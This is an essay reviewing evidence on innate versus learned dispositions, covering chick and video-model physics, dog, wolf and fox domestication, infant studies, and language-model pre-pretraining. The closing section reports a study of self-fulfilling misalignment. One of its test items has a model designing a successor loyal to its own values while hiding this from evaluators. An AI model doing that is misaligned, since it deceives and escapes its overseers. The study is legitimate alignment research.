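Networks that had to act did much worse. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) compared artificial agents with chicks raised with one object on one background. The chicks recognized the object on new backgrounds. The agents learned by reinforcement, with a reward that grew as the object filled more of their view, and none passed the test. Giving them vision systems already trained on large collections of images didn't help. Parts of those systems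 separated the object from its background correctly, so Garimella and colleagues suspect the agents struggled to work out which features to use.

Samantha Wood (2026), who worked on all three studies, has since described perceptual and cognitive abilities that emerge when a general-purpose network controls a body specialized for its tasks, though that body would still have to evolve.

### Learning physics from video

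Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, challenged core knowledge more directly. Their model, V-JEPA, learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It predicts an abstract representation of what is missing, which it also has to learn, instead of the individual pixels. The researchers then borrowed the method used with babies and measured the model's surprise:

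surprise = | predicted representation − actual representation |

One test of intuitive physics shows a model a possible and an impossible video, and the model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. V-JEPA passed on 98 per cent of pairs in one benchmark, but only 66 and 62 per cent in two others, where guessing gives 50. It did well on object permanence but scored near chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. A version trained on just 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent on the first benchmark, but training repeated those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video.

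In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) report that this version scored only 54 per cent on a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes and moving cameras, compared with 96 per cent for people. They also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50 per cent. A larger model trained on more than a million hours scored only 52 per cent, so neither childlike video nor much more video was enough to bring a model close to human performance.

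A different design got more from a child's experience. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a full video frame from a tenth of it and an earlier frame. To find an object, they shifted a small patch of the image and checked what else the network predicted would move with it. After training on 868 hours of children's head-camera video, the network scored near 100 per cent on most tests of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child, shown once and in order of the child's age, did about as well. But the tests didn't include object permanence, which requires a longer memory than the network had.

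Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". On this view, evolution supplies the architecture, the learning rule and short procedures for extracting answers, such as the one for finding objects, while experience supplies the content. The innate parts would fit easily in a genome.

### What success from random weights shows

When a network learns a skill from random weights, its input must have contained enough information for a learner with that design and amount of practice to learn it. This weakens the argument that a skill has to be innate because an animal's experience is too poor to teach it. But it doesn't show that the animal learns the skill, because evolution can make a learnable skill innate when being born with it saves time (the Baldwin effect). Training on a chick's view of the world also can't explain a preference that chicks show the first time they see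 anything move.

The failure of Garimella and colleagues' agents is also weak evidence that chicks are born knowing how to separate objects from backgrounds, because the agents' learning algorithms may have been poor.

A network can have priors even if its weights start out random. Pandey and colleagues chose an objective that treats successive images as alike, and Aw and colleagues designed the procedures for reading out answers. In an animal, evolution would have to supply the equivalents. *Computational origins of shape perception* points out that nativists and empiricists both accept that genes provide priors. Nativists think these priors concern particular subjects, such as objects and number, while empiricists think they are general.

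Training a network in the teleporting world would be a more revealing comparison. The object's behaviour there was perfectly regular, so a network trained only to predict it should learn to expect teleportation, which the chicks never learned to do.

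## Whether breeding or upbringing makes an animal sociable

The chicks in the teleporting world kept an inherited expectation about objects. Developers worry less about expectations of that kind than about how a model will treat people. The closest parallel in animals is friendliness or fear towards humans. Domestic animals are friendlier than their wild relatives, but most of them also grow up around people, so either breeding or upbringing could be the cause. To separate the two, researchers can raise wild and domestic animals in the same way, or raise similar animals in different ways.

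### Wolves and dogs

Dogs descend from wolves that people began to domesticate between 15,000 and 40,000 years ago. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies whose upbringing gave them more contact with people. People fed the wolf puppies by hand and slept beside them from about two weeks of age, while the dog puppies stayed mostly with their mothers and littermates.

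In the main task, a person hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed to the one with the food or put a block beside it. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 chose correctly more often than chance, while none of the 26 wolf puppies did. The dog puppies were also about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. They weren't simply cleverer, since the two groups did equally well on tests of memory and self-control.

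Other work complicates the result on gestures. According to *The Indispensable Dog*, hand-reared wolves can follow pointing, and dogs that don't live as pets follow it less well than pets do. Temperament may explain some of the difference between dogs and wolves, because an animal that is struggling or biting can miss a gesture it might otherwise have understood. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, found that wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that wolf pups also bit her.

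Wolves can also become close to a particular person. Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*, hand-raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies on the same routine from the age of ten days. At 23 weeks, each animal took a test psychologists devised for human infants, in which a familiar caregiver and a stranger come and go over seven two-minute episodes. Both species greeted the caregiver more than the stranger, had more physical contact with her and were more likely to follow her when she left.

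The wolves crouched only when the stranger was in the room, even though they, like the dogs, had already met groups of up to 15 strangers. The dogs showed no measurable fear of her. The wolves also paced for much of the test, but far less once the caregiver returned. So upbringing gave both species a person they preferred, but only the dogs were at ease with someone new. Ten wolves from three litters are a small sample, though, and the test could easily have missed subtler differences.

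Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023) objected in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation”* that a few preferences don't amount to attachment, and that none of the animals had a dedicated caretaker because several people had shared in raising them. Miklósi and Topál had earlier helped develop the theory that attachment to humans evolved in dogs after domestication. Hansen Wheat and colleagues replied in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* that the familiar person had spent more time with the puppies than anyone else.

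The disagreement is partly about what attachment means. *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* explains that many companions can calm a stressed animal, but no other familiar person can replace an attachment figure. Hansen Wheat and colleagues compared the caregiver only with a stranger, so their test can't show whether another familiar person would have done just as well.

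An earlier experiment by Topál's group found no sign that 16-week-old wolves distinguished their carer from a stranger. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* recounts that each of those wolves had grown up in a foster parent's home, which should have favoured a close bond. But the wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs still lived with their owners, so the two groups differed in recent experience as well as species.

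### What heritability measures

Family trees provide another kind of evidence. If close relatives behave more alike than distant ones under similar conditions, genes probably explain some of the differences between individuals. Geneticists express this as heritability:

h² = V_A / V_P

V_P is the total variation in a trait within a population, and V_A is the part that comes from the summed effects of inherited genes.

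Bray, Gnanadesikan and colleagues (2021), in *Early-emerging and highly heritable sensitivity to human communication in dogs*, tested 375 eight-week-old puppies. Genetic differences accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in how well the puppies followed pointing and how much attention they paid to human faces. The University of Arizona's *Puppies are Wired to Communicate With People, Study Shows* (2021) describes the tasks. In the pointing task, the researchers taped a treat inside each of two cups, so that the puppies couldn't find the right one by smell. In another, they spoke to each puppy in the high-pitched voice people use with babies and timed how long it looked at them.

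The puppies followed gestures from the first trial and didn't improve with practice, which suggests that they hadn't learned the skill during the test, but they could have learned some of it earlier. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs’ heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, point out that these future assistance dogs had met people every day, and that their breeders were asked to start handling exercises on the fifth day of life. They also note that the pointing finger stayed close to the cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to whatever was near the finger. In the gaze task, the talking person was the only interesting thing in the enclosure. The puppies may have inherited a longer attention span or more boldness, neither of which is specifically social. In the other three tasks, heritability was below 20 per cent.

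Even adult dogs do little better than guessing when a pointing gesture is harder to follow. Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *ManyDogs 1*, analysed results for 455 dogs from 20 research sites. The experimenter pointed only briefly, with the arm farther from the cup. Dogs chose correctly 53 per cent of the time when the experimenter first made eye contact and said the dog's name, and 52 per cent when the experimenter only cleared their throat. Both figures were slightly but reliably above chance. How well dogs appear to understand people therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter points.

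Heritability estimates for working dogs also vary by trait. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* puts the heritability of behaviours in guide dogs between 0.08 and 0.21, while *Holding back the genes* gives 0.46 for fear in guide dogs. The latter also reports that breeders have used such estimates to raise the share of dogs that complete their training.

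These heritability figures measure how much of the variation in friendliness among dogs is genetic, and so how much variation breeders can still select from. They don't measure how much of a dog's friendliness comes from domestication. If every dog inherited exactly the same liking for people, the trait's heritability among dogs would be zero, because they wouldn't differ genetically in it, even though breeding would explain all of it. Only comparing dogs with wolves raised in similar ways can show what domestication changed.

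### Sixty years of friendly foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev suspected that selecting animals for tameness alone could reproduce domestication. In 1959 he began testing this with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that foxes could breed only if they responded to an experimenter in a friendly way, for example by whining and wagging their tails. About 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females bred in each generation.

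Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, gave its results in *Early Canid Domestication: The Farm-Fox Experiment* (1999). Experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. They didn't train the foxes, and they limited human contact so that differences in behaviour would mostly reflect genes. Pups in the friendliest class, like dogs, whimpered for attention and licked people. This class made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and between 70 and 80 per cent by 1999.

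A standard formula in animal breeding shows why progress could be so fast:

R = h² S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. If friendliness followed a bell curve, breeding from the top 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females would make S about 1.7 standard deviations. Trut attributed to genes about 35 per cent of the variation in how the foxes responded to people. Multiplying S by that share gives an R of about 0.6 standard deviations in a single generation. Real gains would be smaller, because behaviour in a short test is a noisy measure and selection gradually uses up genetic variation.

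The foxes' mothers could still have passed on calmness through their care. To test this, Belyaev and Trut moved embryos between tame foxes and foxes from a second line, which they had bred for aggression. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the pups behaved like their genetic mothers, whichever fox had carried and raised them. Selection also changed the foxes' physiology. According to *Being a Dog*, the tame foxes had much lower blood levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

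The foxes usually said to have gone from wild to doglike in a few generations were descended from farmed animals. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2020) showed that the founders' ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. *Fear and Foxes* adds that mitochondrial DNA supports this history, and that the Canadian foxes were valued for reproducing in captivity as well as for their fur. *Being a Dog* puts the earlier selection for docility at more than 50 generations. *The taming of the neural crest* had already noted in 2016 that the foxes were not wild.

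Lord and colleagues mainly wanted to challenge the "domestication syndrome", the theory that selection for tameness also brings floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Some of these traits already existed in the Canadian foxes, so Belyaev's selection can't have created them. Because his foxes came from farmed stock, the experiment also doesn't show how long it takes to tame a wild species. But that doesn't explain the difference between the friendly and aggressive lines, since both came from farmed stock.

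### A chimpanzee in the family

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried the reverse experiment, changing an animal's upbringing without changing its genes. They took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived. They dressed, fed, bathed and cuddled both in the same way. They described the results in *The Ape and the Child* (1933).

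Gua adapted quickly. She learned to eat with a spoon and drink from a cup, kissed people to make up after a scolding, and at first obeyed spoken requests better than Donald did. She became so attached to Winthrop that she panicked when he left. By the end, she responded to 95 words and phrases and Donald to 107. But she never learned to speak, though the Kelloggs tried to shape her lips to say "papa". Donald, meanwhile, started to copy her food barks.

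Home rearing changed whom Gua clung to and many of her habits, but it didn't give her human speech. The evidence comes from only one chimpanzee and one child. Gua had also spent her first months with her own mother, and the Kelloggs had no similar chimpanzee raised among chimpanzees for comparison. Her attachment to Winthrop is a little like Lorenz's geese following his boots, in that she and the geese inherited a tendency to attach to a caregiver and attached to an unusual one.

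### Do babies prefer helpers?

Researchers can't breed humans for friendliness or raise them with another species, so they have looked for social preferences that appear early. The best-known evidence comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, the chance of all 12 picking the helper would have been 1 in 4,096.

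*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* soon offered a simpler explanation. The videos contained conspicuous events unrelated to kindness, such as the climber bouncing when it reached the top, and babies might have liked whichever character came before the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. This suggests that babies needed to see the climber as wanting something.

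Later attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest attempt was *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues in ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same study together. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed results from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was chosen by 49.3 per cent. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object with no eyes or goal, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half.

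With roughly 300 infants in the helper condition, a result as low as 49 per cent would be very unlikely if 60 per cent of babies really preferred helpers under this procedure. The original figures of 88 and 100 per cent are therefore almost certainly far too high for babies in general, at least when they watch this kind of show.

Defenders of the original finding argue that the procedure may explain the failed replications. ManyBabies used videos instead of live puppets, and PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* mentions an earlier replication that seemed to fail because the characters' googly eyes faced the wrong way. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, which did find a preference, suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that a story about a ball may work better than the one about the hill.

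These explanations are plausible, but they make the preference less impressive, because a deep-rooted liking for kindness shouldn't vanish when a puppet show is on a screen. The newborns in Geraci and colleagues' experiments also watched videos, and they looked longer at helping, so video can't be the whole problem unless looking and reaching measure different things.

*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* proposes that babies take helping as a sign that one character cares about another. A baby could infer this without concluding that the helper is kind to everyone. Even a firm preference for helpers would show what babies like in others, not whether they are disposed to help.

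Studies of twins measure helpful behaviour more directly. Identical twins share nearly all their genetic variants, and fraternal twins share about half of those that differ between people. If r_MZ and r_DZ are the correlations between identical and fraternal twins, researchers can estimate heritability and the effect of a shared home as:

h² ≈ 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

c² ≈ 2r_DZ − r_MZ

For example, correlations of 0.64 and 0.34 would give 0.60 for genes and 0.04 for the shared home. Knafo and Plomin used a fuller version of this method in *Prosocial Behavior From Early to Middle Childhood* (2006), with parents' ratings of more than 9,000 twin pairs. Between the ages of two and seven, the genetic share rose from 0.32 to 0.61, while the share from the twins' common environment fell from 0.47 to 0.03.

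Upbringing can still matter, because the estimates cover only the range of homes in the study, and very few of those children grew up without anyone to care for them. Parents may also rate identical twins as more alike than they are, although teachers' ratings at age seven gave broadly similar results.

### A window that closes

An animal from a friendly breed can still grow up unfriendly. For *Critical Period in the Social Development of Dogs* (1961), Freedman, King and Elliot raised puppies with their mothers in a fenced field, away from people. Most of the puppies spent one week indoors with people, starting at two, three, five, seven or nine weeks of age. A control group did not, and by 14 weeks those puppies were too afraid of people to form normal relationships with them. The researchers concluded that puppies are open to people from about two and a half weeks of age until between nine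 and thirteen weeks.

Biologists call such a stretch a sensitive period, and domestication seems to have made it later in dogs. Kathryn Lord found in *A Comparison of the Sensory Development of Wolves and Dogs* (2013) that both species begin to smell, hear and see at about the same ages. However, wolf pups start exploring at two weeks, when they can smell but not yet see or hear, while dogs start at four weeks. Lord thinks this is why wolves need intensive human contact before they are three weeks old, whereas dogs need much less and can have it later.

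Selection had a similar effect in the foxes. Trut reported that fear of unfamiliar things appears at about six weeks in ordinary farm foxes but at nine weeks or later in the friendly line. A pup that isn't yet afraid will approach people and learn that they are harmless, which a frightened pup won't learn because it keeps its distance. A modest inherited delay can therefore make a large difference to what the animal learns.

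Contact also seems to have diminishing returns. *Optimising Puppy Socialisation* describes a training programme that gave some puppies extra experiences in their early weeks. At six months, fearfulness and aggression towards people still differed between litters, but the extra training no longer had a detectable effect. Littermates share a mother and a first home as well as genes, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. Experience after the first weeks matters too. *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* cites evidence that dogs not exposed to towns between three and six months of age tend to show more avoidance and aggression, and that adolescence may be another sensitive period.

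Human children also need early care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions to foster families or to the usual care. According to Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010), 49 per cent of the fostered children had a secure attachment to their caregiver at three and a half, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Children who joined a family before the age of two did better than those who joined later. The random assignment shows that upbringing caused the difference, even though shared homes have a small effect in twin studies.

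In dogs and foxes, breeding seems to have changed how easily the animals are frightened, how much people interest them and how long they stay open to new company. Genes could set all of these traits without locating a learned concept of "human", so the evidence fits Turner's argument. The traits make trust easy to acquire, somewhat as prepared learning does. Whether an animal comes to trust people at all, and which people it prefers, still depends on whom it meets while it is open to new company.

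### Breeders and developers

In selective breeding, as in AI training but not natural selection, someone chooses what to reward. But Belyaev could only choose which foxes bred. He couldn't adjust a fox's brain the way gradient descent adjusts a network, and he had to wait for useful genetic variation to appear in the next litter.

Belyaev's limited control may have made the result more trustworthy. He selected for behaviour in a short test, and the foxes that passed also had a weaker stress response. Lowering fear was apparently an easy way for genes to produce friendly behaviour, and it also works outside the test. A network has far more ways to produce friendly answers, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that some of them may involve nothing like goodwill.

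Models also have no obvious equivalent of a puppy's sensitive period, which ends on a biological timetable, partly because fear sets in. A model's weights stay as changeable as the developer's step size allows. If early training does have a lasting effect on a model, the cause must be what the network has learned, and researchers can look for it by changing the order of training.

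## Giving a language model a prior before its main training

Researchers can change a network's starting point by training it on something else first and keeping the weights, which is much more direct than Belyaev's method with foxes, where he could only choose the parents. This helps when nobody knows how to build the desired prior into an architecture. Convolution makes an image classifier process every part of a picture the same way, but no comparable component biases a network toward rules with short descriptions.

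### Evolving a starting point for language

McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network with that preference because such a preference might explain how people learn so much about a language from so few examples. They first wrote the prior as a program that generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule (AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on). The program builds each rule from a few operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them or repeating one. It picks each operation with some probability, so simple languages come up more often. If every operation had a probability of 1 in 10, a language that needed two operations would be 100 times as likely as one that needed four.

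They then drew 25,000 languages from this program and meta-trained an LSTM on them, an older type of network that reads one token at a time. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on at most 200 strings, then used its errors on further strings to adjust the original's starting weights.

Few experiments imitate evolution's outer loop more closely. Each language is like a short life, in which what the copy of the model learns is discarded with the copy and only the starting point carries over to the next. However, this outer optimizer uses a gradient that gives a direction of change for every weight, while natural selection depends only on which animals leave offspring. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only as a tool and don't claim that people got their priors this way.

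They tested the network on 56 formal languages it had not seen. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task. The meta-trained network needed about as many as the Bayesian program, and it learned each language in five minutes or less, while the program took up to seven days.

The prior was also roughly the one they had intended. When they left repetition out of the program that generated the languages, the resulting network was much worse at learning languages that required it.

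Finally, they trained the network on 8.6 million words of English that parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The meta-trained network reached 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of less than half a per cent. The meta-trained network had a clearer advantage on sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

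McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages, mixed into one dataset, and it worked substantially worse than meta-learning. This counts somewhat against Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution, since a network trained to predict text from many languages was less prepared to learn new ones than a network trained specifically to learn new languages. But the network was small and was not a transformer.

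### Whether the starting weights are a prior

According to *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), starting weights learned in this way are a prior, and the method corresponds to a form of Bayesian inference. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute this for McCoy and Griffiths's network. They point out that the mathematical result behind the claim assumes a much simpler kind of learning. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout, whereas this network starts with good weights and then only minimizes its error on the examples.

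The difference showed up with longer training. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the network's error on the training strings kept falling, but its error on new strings rose. They also tested a language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string would end for up to 38 As but failed on everything longer. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works at any length.

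Getting from 16 to 38 is still real generalization, so the starting weights clearly help. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training gives the network reusable circuits, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simplicity. They found that meta-training on a single formal language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, provided that the language required a useful circuit. If they are right, an outer optimizer may produce a small set of circuits that looks like a broad prior.

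### Brackets before English

A simpler method, called pre-pretraining, skips the inner loop and trains a model on artificial data before the usual text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of data for this first stage in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Three kinds were strings of brackets, in which a closing bracket depends on an earlier opening one, much as a verb may depend on a subject many words back. The others included copied sequences, random strings and extra web text. The researchers then trained each model, a transformer with 160 million parameters, on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table gives each model's final loss on new web text, where lower is better, using the best amount of first-stage training they found for each formal language.

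| First stage | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of bracket, free to cross | ( [ { ] ) } | 3.741 |
| Several kinds of bracket, properly nested | ( [ { } ] ) | 3.743 |
| Extra web text | | 3.754 |
| One kind of bracket | ( ( ) ) | 3.760 |
| None | | 3.780 |
| Copying | 1 2 3 1 2 3 | 3.792 |
| Random integers | | 3.798 |

Hu and colleagues had predicted that the best language would be hierarchical and simple enough for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. Crossing brackets meet both conditions. Nested brackets of several kinds fail the second, yet models trained on them first reached almost the same loss, with a difference well within the variation between runs. Crossing brackets needed only half as much training to give their full benefit, which is stronger evidence for the prediction.

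Training on crossing brackets worked best at 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, and longer training on them made the model worse at English. In a single run, a model with a billion parameters that went through the same first stage reached a given loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, instead of 1.63 billion, a saving of 33 per cent.

Hu and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, to find out what it had kept from the bracket stage. After that stage, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half. The model predicted English and judged grammar better with only these heads than with a random half or with the heads that had mattered less for brackets, though it did better still with all of them.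 English training had evidently reused heads that the model had developed for brackets.

The saving is less dependable than it appears from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages, with two tokenizers and three random seeds. For the smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket data improved results with every seed, 6 made them worse with every seed, and 22 gave mixed results. English was by far the most consistent language, with gains for every seed in seven of its eight combinations.

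### Cellular automata and other synthetic data

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on cellular automata instead of brackets. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the same local rule. The researchers used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small network with random weights supplied a new rule for each sequence. The language model learned to predict how the grids would develop. Since the rule changed with each sequence, the model couldn't memorize the answers and had to work out the rule from the earlier grids. Training on ordinary documents also encourages this kind of in-context learning, but in a less pure form.

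They trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, and then on up to 98 billion tokens of text. Across web text, mathematics and code, the first stage mostly lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent, and models reached a given perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. This first stage worked better than one using 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. For example, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

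Resetting the attention layers after the first stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Models trained only on the automata had 22 times as many attention heads that search for earlier occurrences of the current token as models with random weights.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, report gains from even smaller amounts. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, which made up between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the training data. The models then matched the loss of ordinary pretraining with 55 per cent of the original web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

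The largest test, reported in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), used models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on crossing brackets reduced the text a 3-billion-parameter model needed by at least 21 billion tokens. But better scores on general tests didn't consistently go with better grammar. They appeared only when the synthetic task had made the model better at retrieving something from far back in the text, such as a list of nouns it had to repeat. Together with Lee and colleagues' results, this suggests that brackets and automata mainly teach a model to find and use earlier information, which is closer to a learning ability than to innate knowledge of grammar.

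### A head start or a different destination

A prior can help a learner in several ways that look alike early in training. Let L₀(n) be the loss of an ordinary model after n tokens of text. Two simple possibilities for a model with a useful prior are:

head start: L(n) = L₀(n + k)

faster learning: L(n) = L₀(s × n)

If the prior gives the model a head start, it saves a fixed number of tokens, k, which matters less as training goes on. The roughly 530 million tokens that Hu and colleagues saved were a third of their run, but they would be less than 0.004 per cent of the 15.1 trillion used to pretrain K2-Horizon's largest model. If the prior makes the model learn faster, the model needs only 1/s as much text, however long training lasts. In both cases, a model without the prior reaches the same loss if it is given enough text.

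A prior can also change what the model finally learns. Two models may predict ordinary text equally well and still behave differently where that text provides little evidence. For example, McCoy and Griffiths's networks had almost identical perplexities on English, but the meta-trained one was better at handling deep nesting, which is rare in speech to children. More text of the same kind might not remove such a difference, because it would contain few relevant sentences.

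The benefit to overall prediction did shrink as McCoy and Griffiths's data grew. In an earlier version of their paper, the prior lowered the largest network's perplexity by 3 per cent (from 23.4 to 22.7) with half the English text, but by less than half a per cent with all of it. But large networks also gained little from the prior when they had very little English. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs some English to adapt a prior it acquired from strings of As and Bs.

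Lee and colleagues' results look more like faster learning, since the speed advantage of their largest model kept growing over 98 billion tokens. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues dispute that reading in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). They reproduced one of the automata experiments and got a similar gain of 5.4 per cent. But changing only the scale of the random numbers that initially represent each token improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the automata then no longer helped. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from making up for a poor random start.

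With well-chosen starting values, brackets and automata still helped when the model trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also found that the synthetic stage never lowered the final loss on text more than using the same amount of computing to train on text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated many times. A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from either kind of synthetic data.

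They found that forgetting was a likely reason, since performance on the synthetic data started to fall as soon as the text stage began. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve text prediction. A model that forgets brackets may still keep the circuits that handled them, and the heads that Hu and colleagues identified did remain useful for English. But Stern and colleagues saw the same decline after a first stage of computer code, which shares many words with English, so new vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

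Yamaguchi and colleagues' results with larger models leave open the possibility of a lasting benefit. The team measured performance on tests as well as on text, and a model can improve at retrieval without much change in its average loss. But they did not vary the scale of the starting values, so the same objection could apply to their gains. For overall prediction, the evidence now suggests that the benefit is a head start, which training on a few billion tokens of text largely erases. It is still unclear whether gains in narrower abilities last longer.

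Repeated learning can make the prior matter more than the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier models in which each Bayesian learner learns a language from a sample produced by the previous one. Each learner sees only a limited sample, so the prior affects what it learns. Over the generations, the influence of the original data fades until the prior alone determines which languages are common. A prior whose effect would disappear in a single long training run could therefore matter more if models learned repeatedly from one another's output.

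### Structure and values

All these experiments give networks biases about structure, such as which strings are simple or where to look for a matching bracket. None shows that a developer could install a value or a motive in the same way.

A developer could adapt McCoy and Griffiths's method to honesty. The outer loop would generate thousands of situations, let a copy of the model learn from a few honest examples in each, and adjust the starting weights until the copies behaved honestly in new cases. If this worked, the model would learn honesty quickly, as monkeys learn to fear snakes, but it might not be honest before it saw any examples. The method would also need an automatic test of honesty, which is much harder to write than a test of whether a string follows a rule.

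The model would then go through ordinary pretraining, where it would have to learn to predict the many lies in the text. By the reasoning above, the prior would be most likely to survive where the text left the matter open, such as how an AI assistant behaves when nothing in the context indicates whether it is honest. McCoy and Griffiths's results are discouraging, because their prior had the intended effects on formal languages like those in its training but less predictable effects on English. Removing the repetition operation made the network worse at nested English phrases, as they expected, but so did removing an operation that seemed to have little to do with nesting.

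## Whether dispositions from pretraining survive later training

Training on brackets and cellular automata mostly teaches a model how to find things in a text. Researchers have studied text about AI to learn whether pretraining can also give a model a disposition. Web data contain a lot of this text, from papers on deceptive models to stories about murderous robots. A model that later has to act as an AI assistant could use it to predict what an assistant would do. If the AIs in that text mostly lie and seize power, the model may do the same. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

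In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. They pretrained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained it on another 50 billion. A complete run, including post-training, cost about $35,000.

The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, the researchers replaced documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, with other documents. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic stories about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of their data. Many of these stories were written as news reports, research papers or film summaries. The AIs behaved badly in one model's stories and well in the other's.

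The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The team asked every question in eight ways, using four versions of the prompt with the answers in both orders, because small models are sensitive to wording and often favour whichever option comes first.

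On the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the baseline model chose the misaligned answer 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. Misaligned stories raised the rate to 51 per cent, while aligned stories cut it to 9 per cent.

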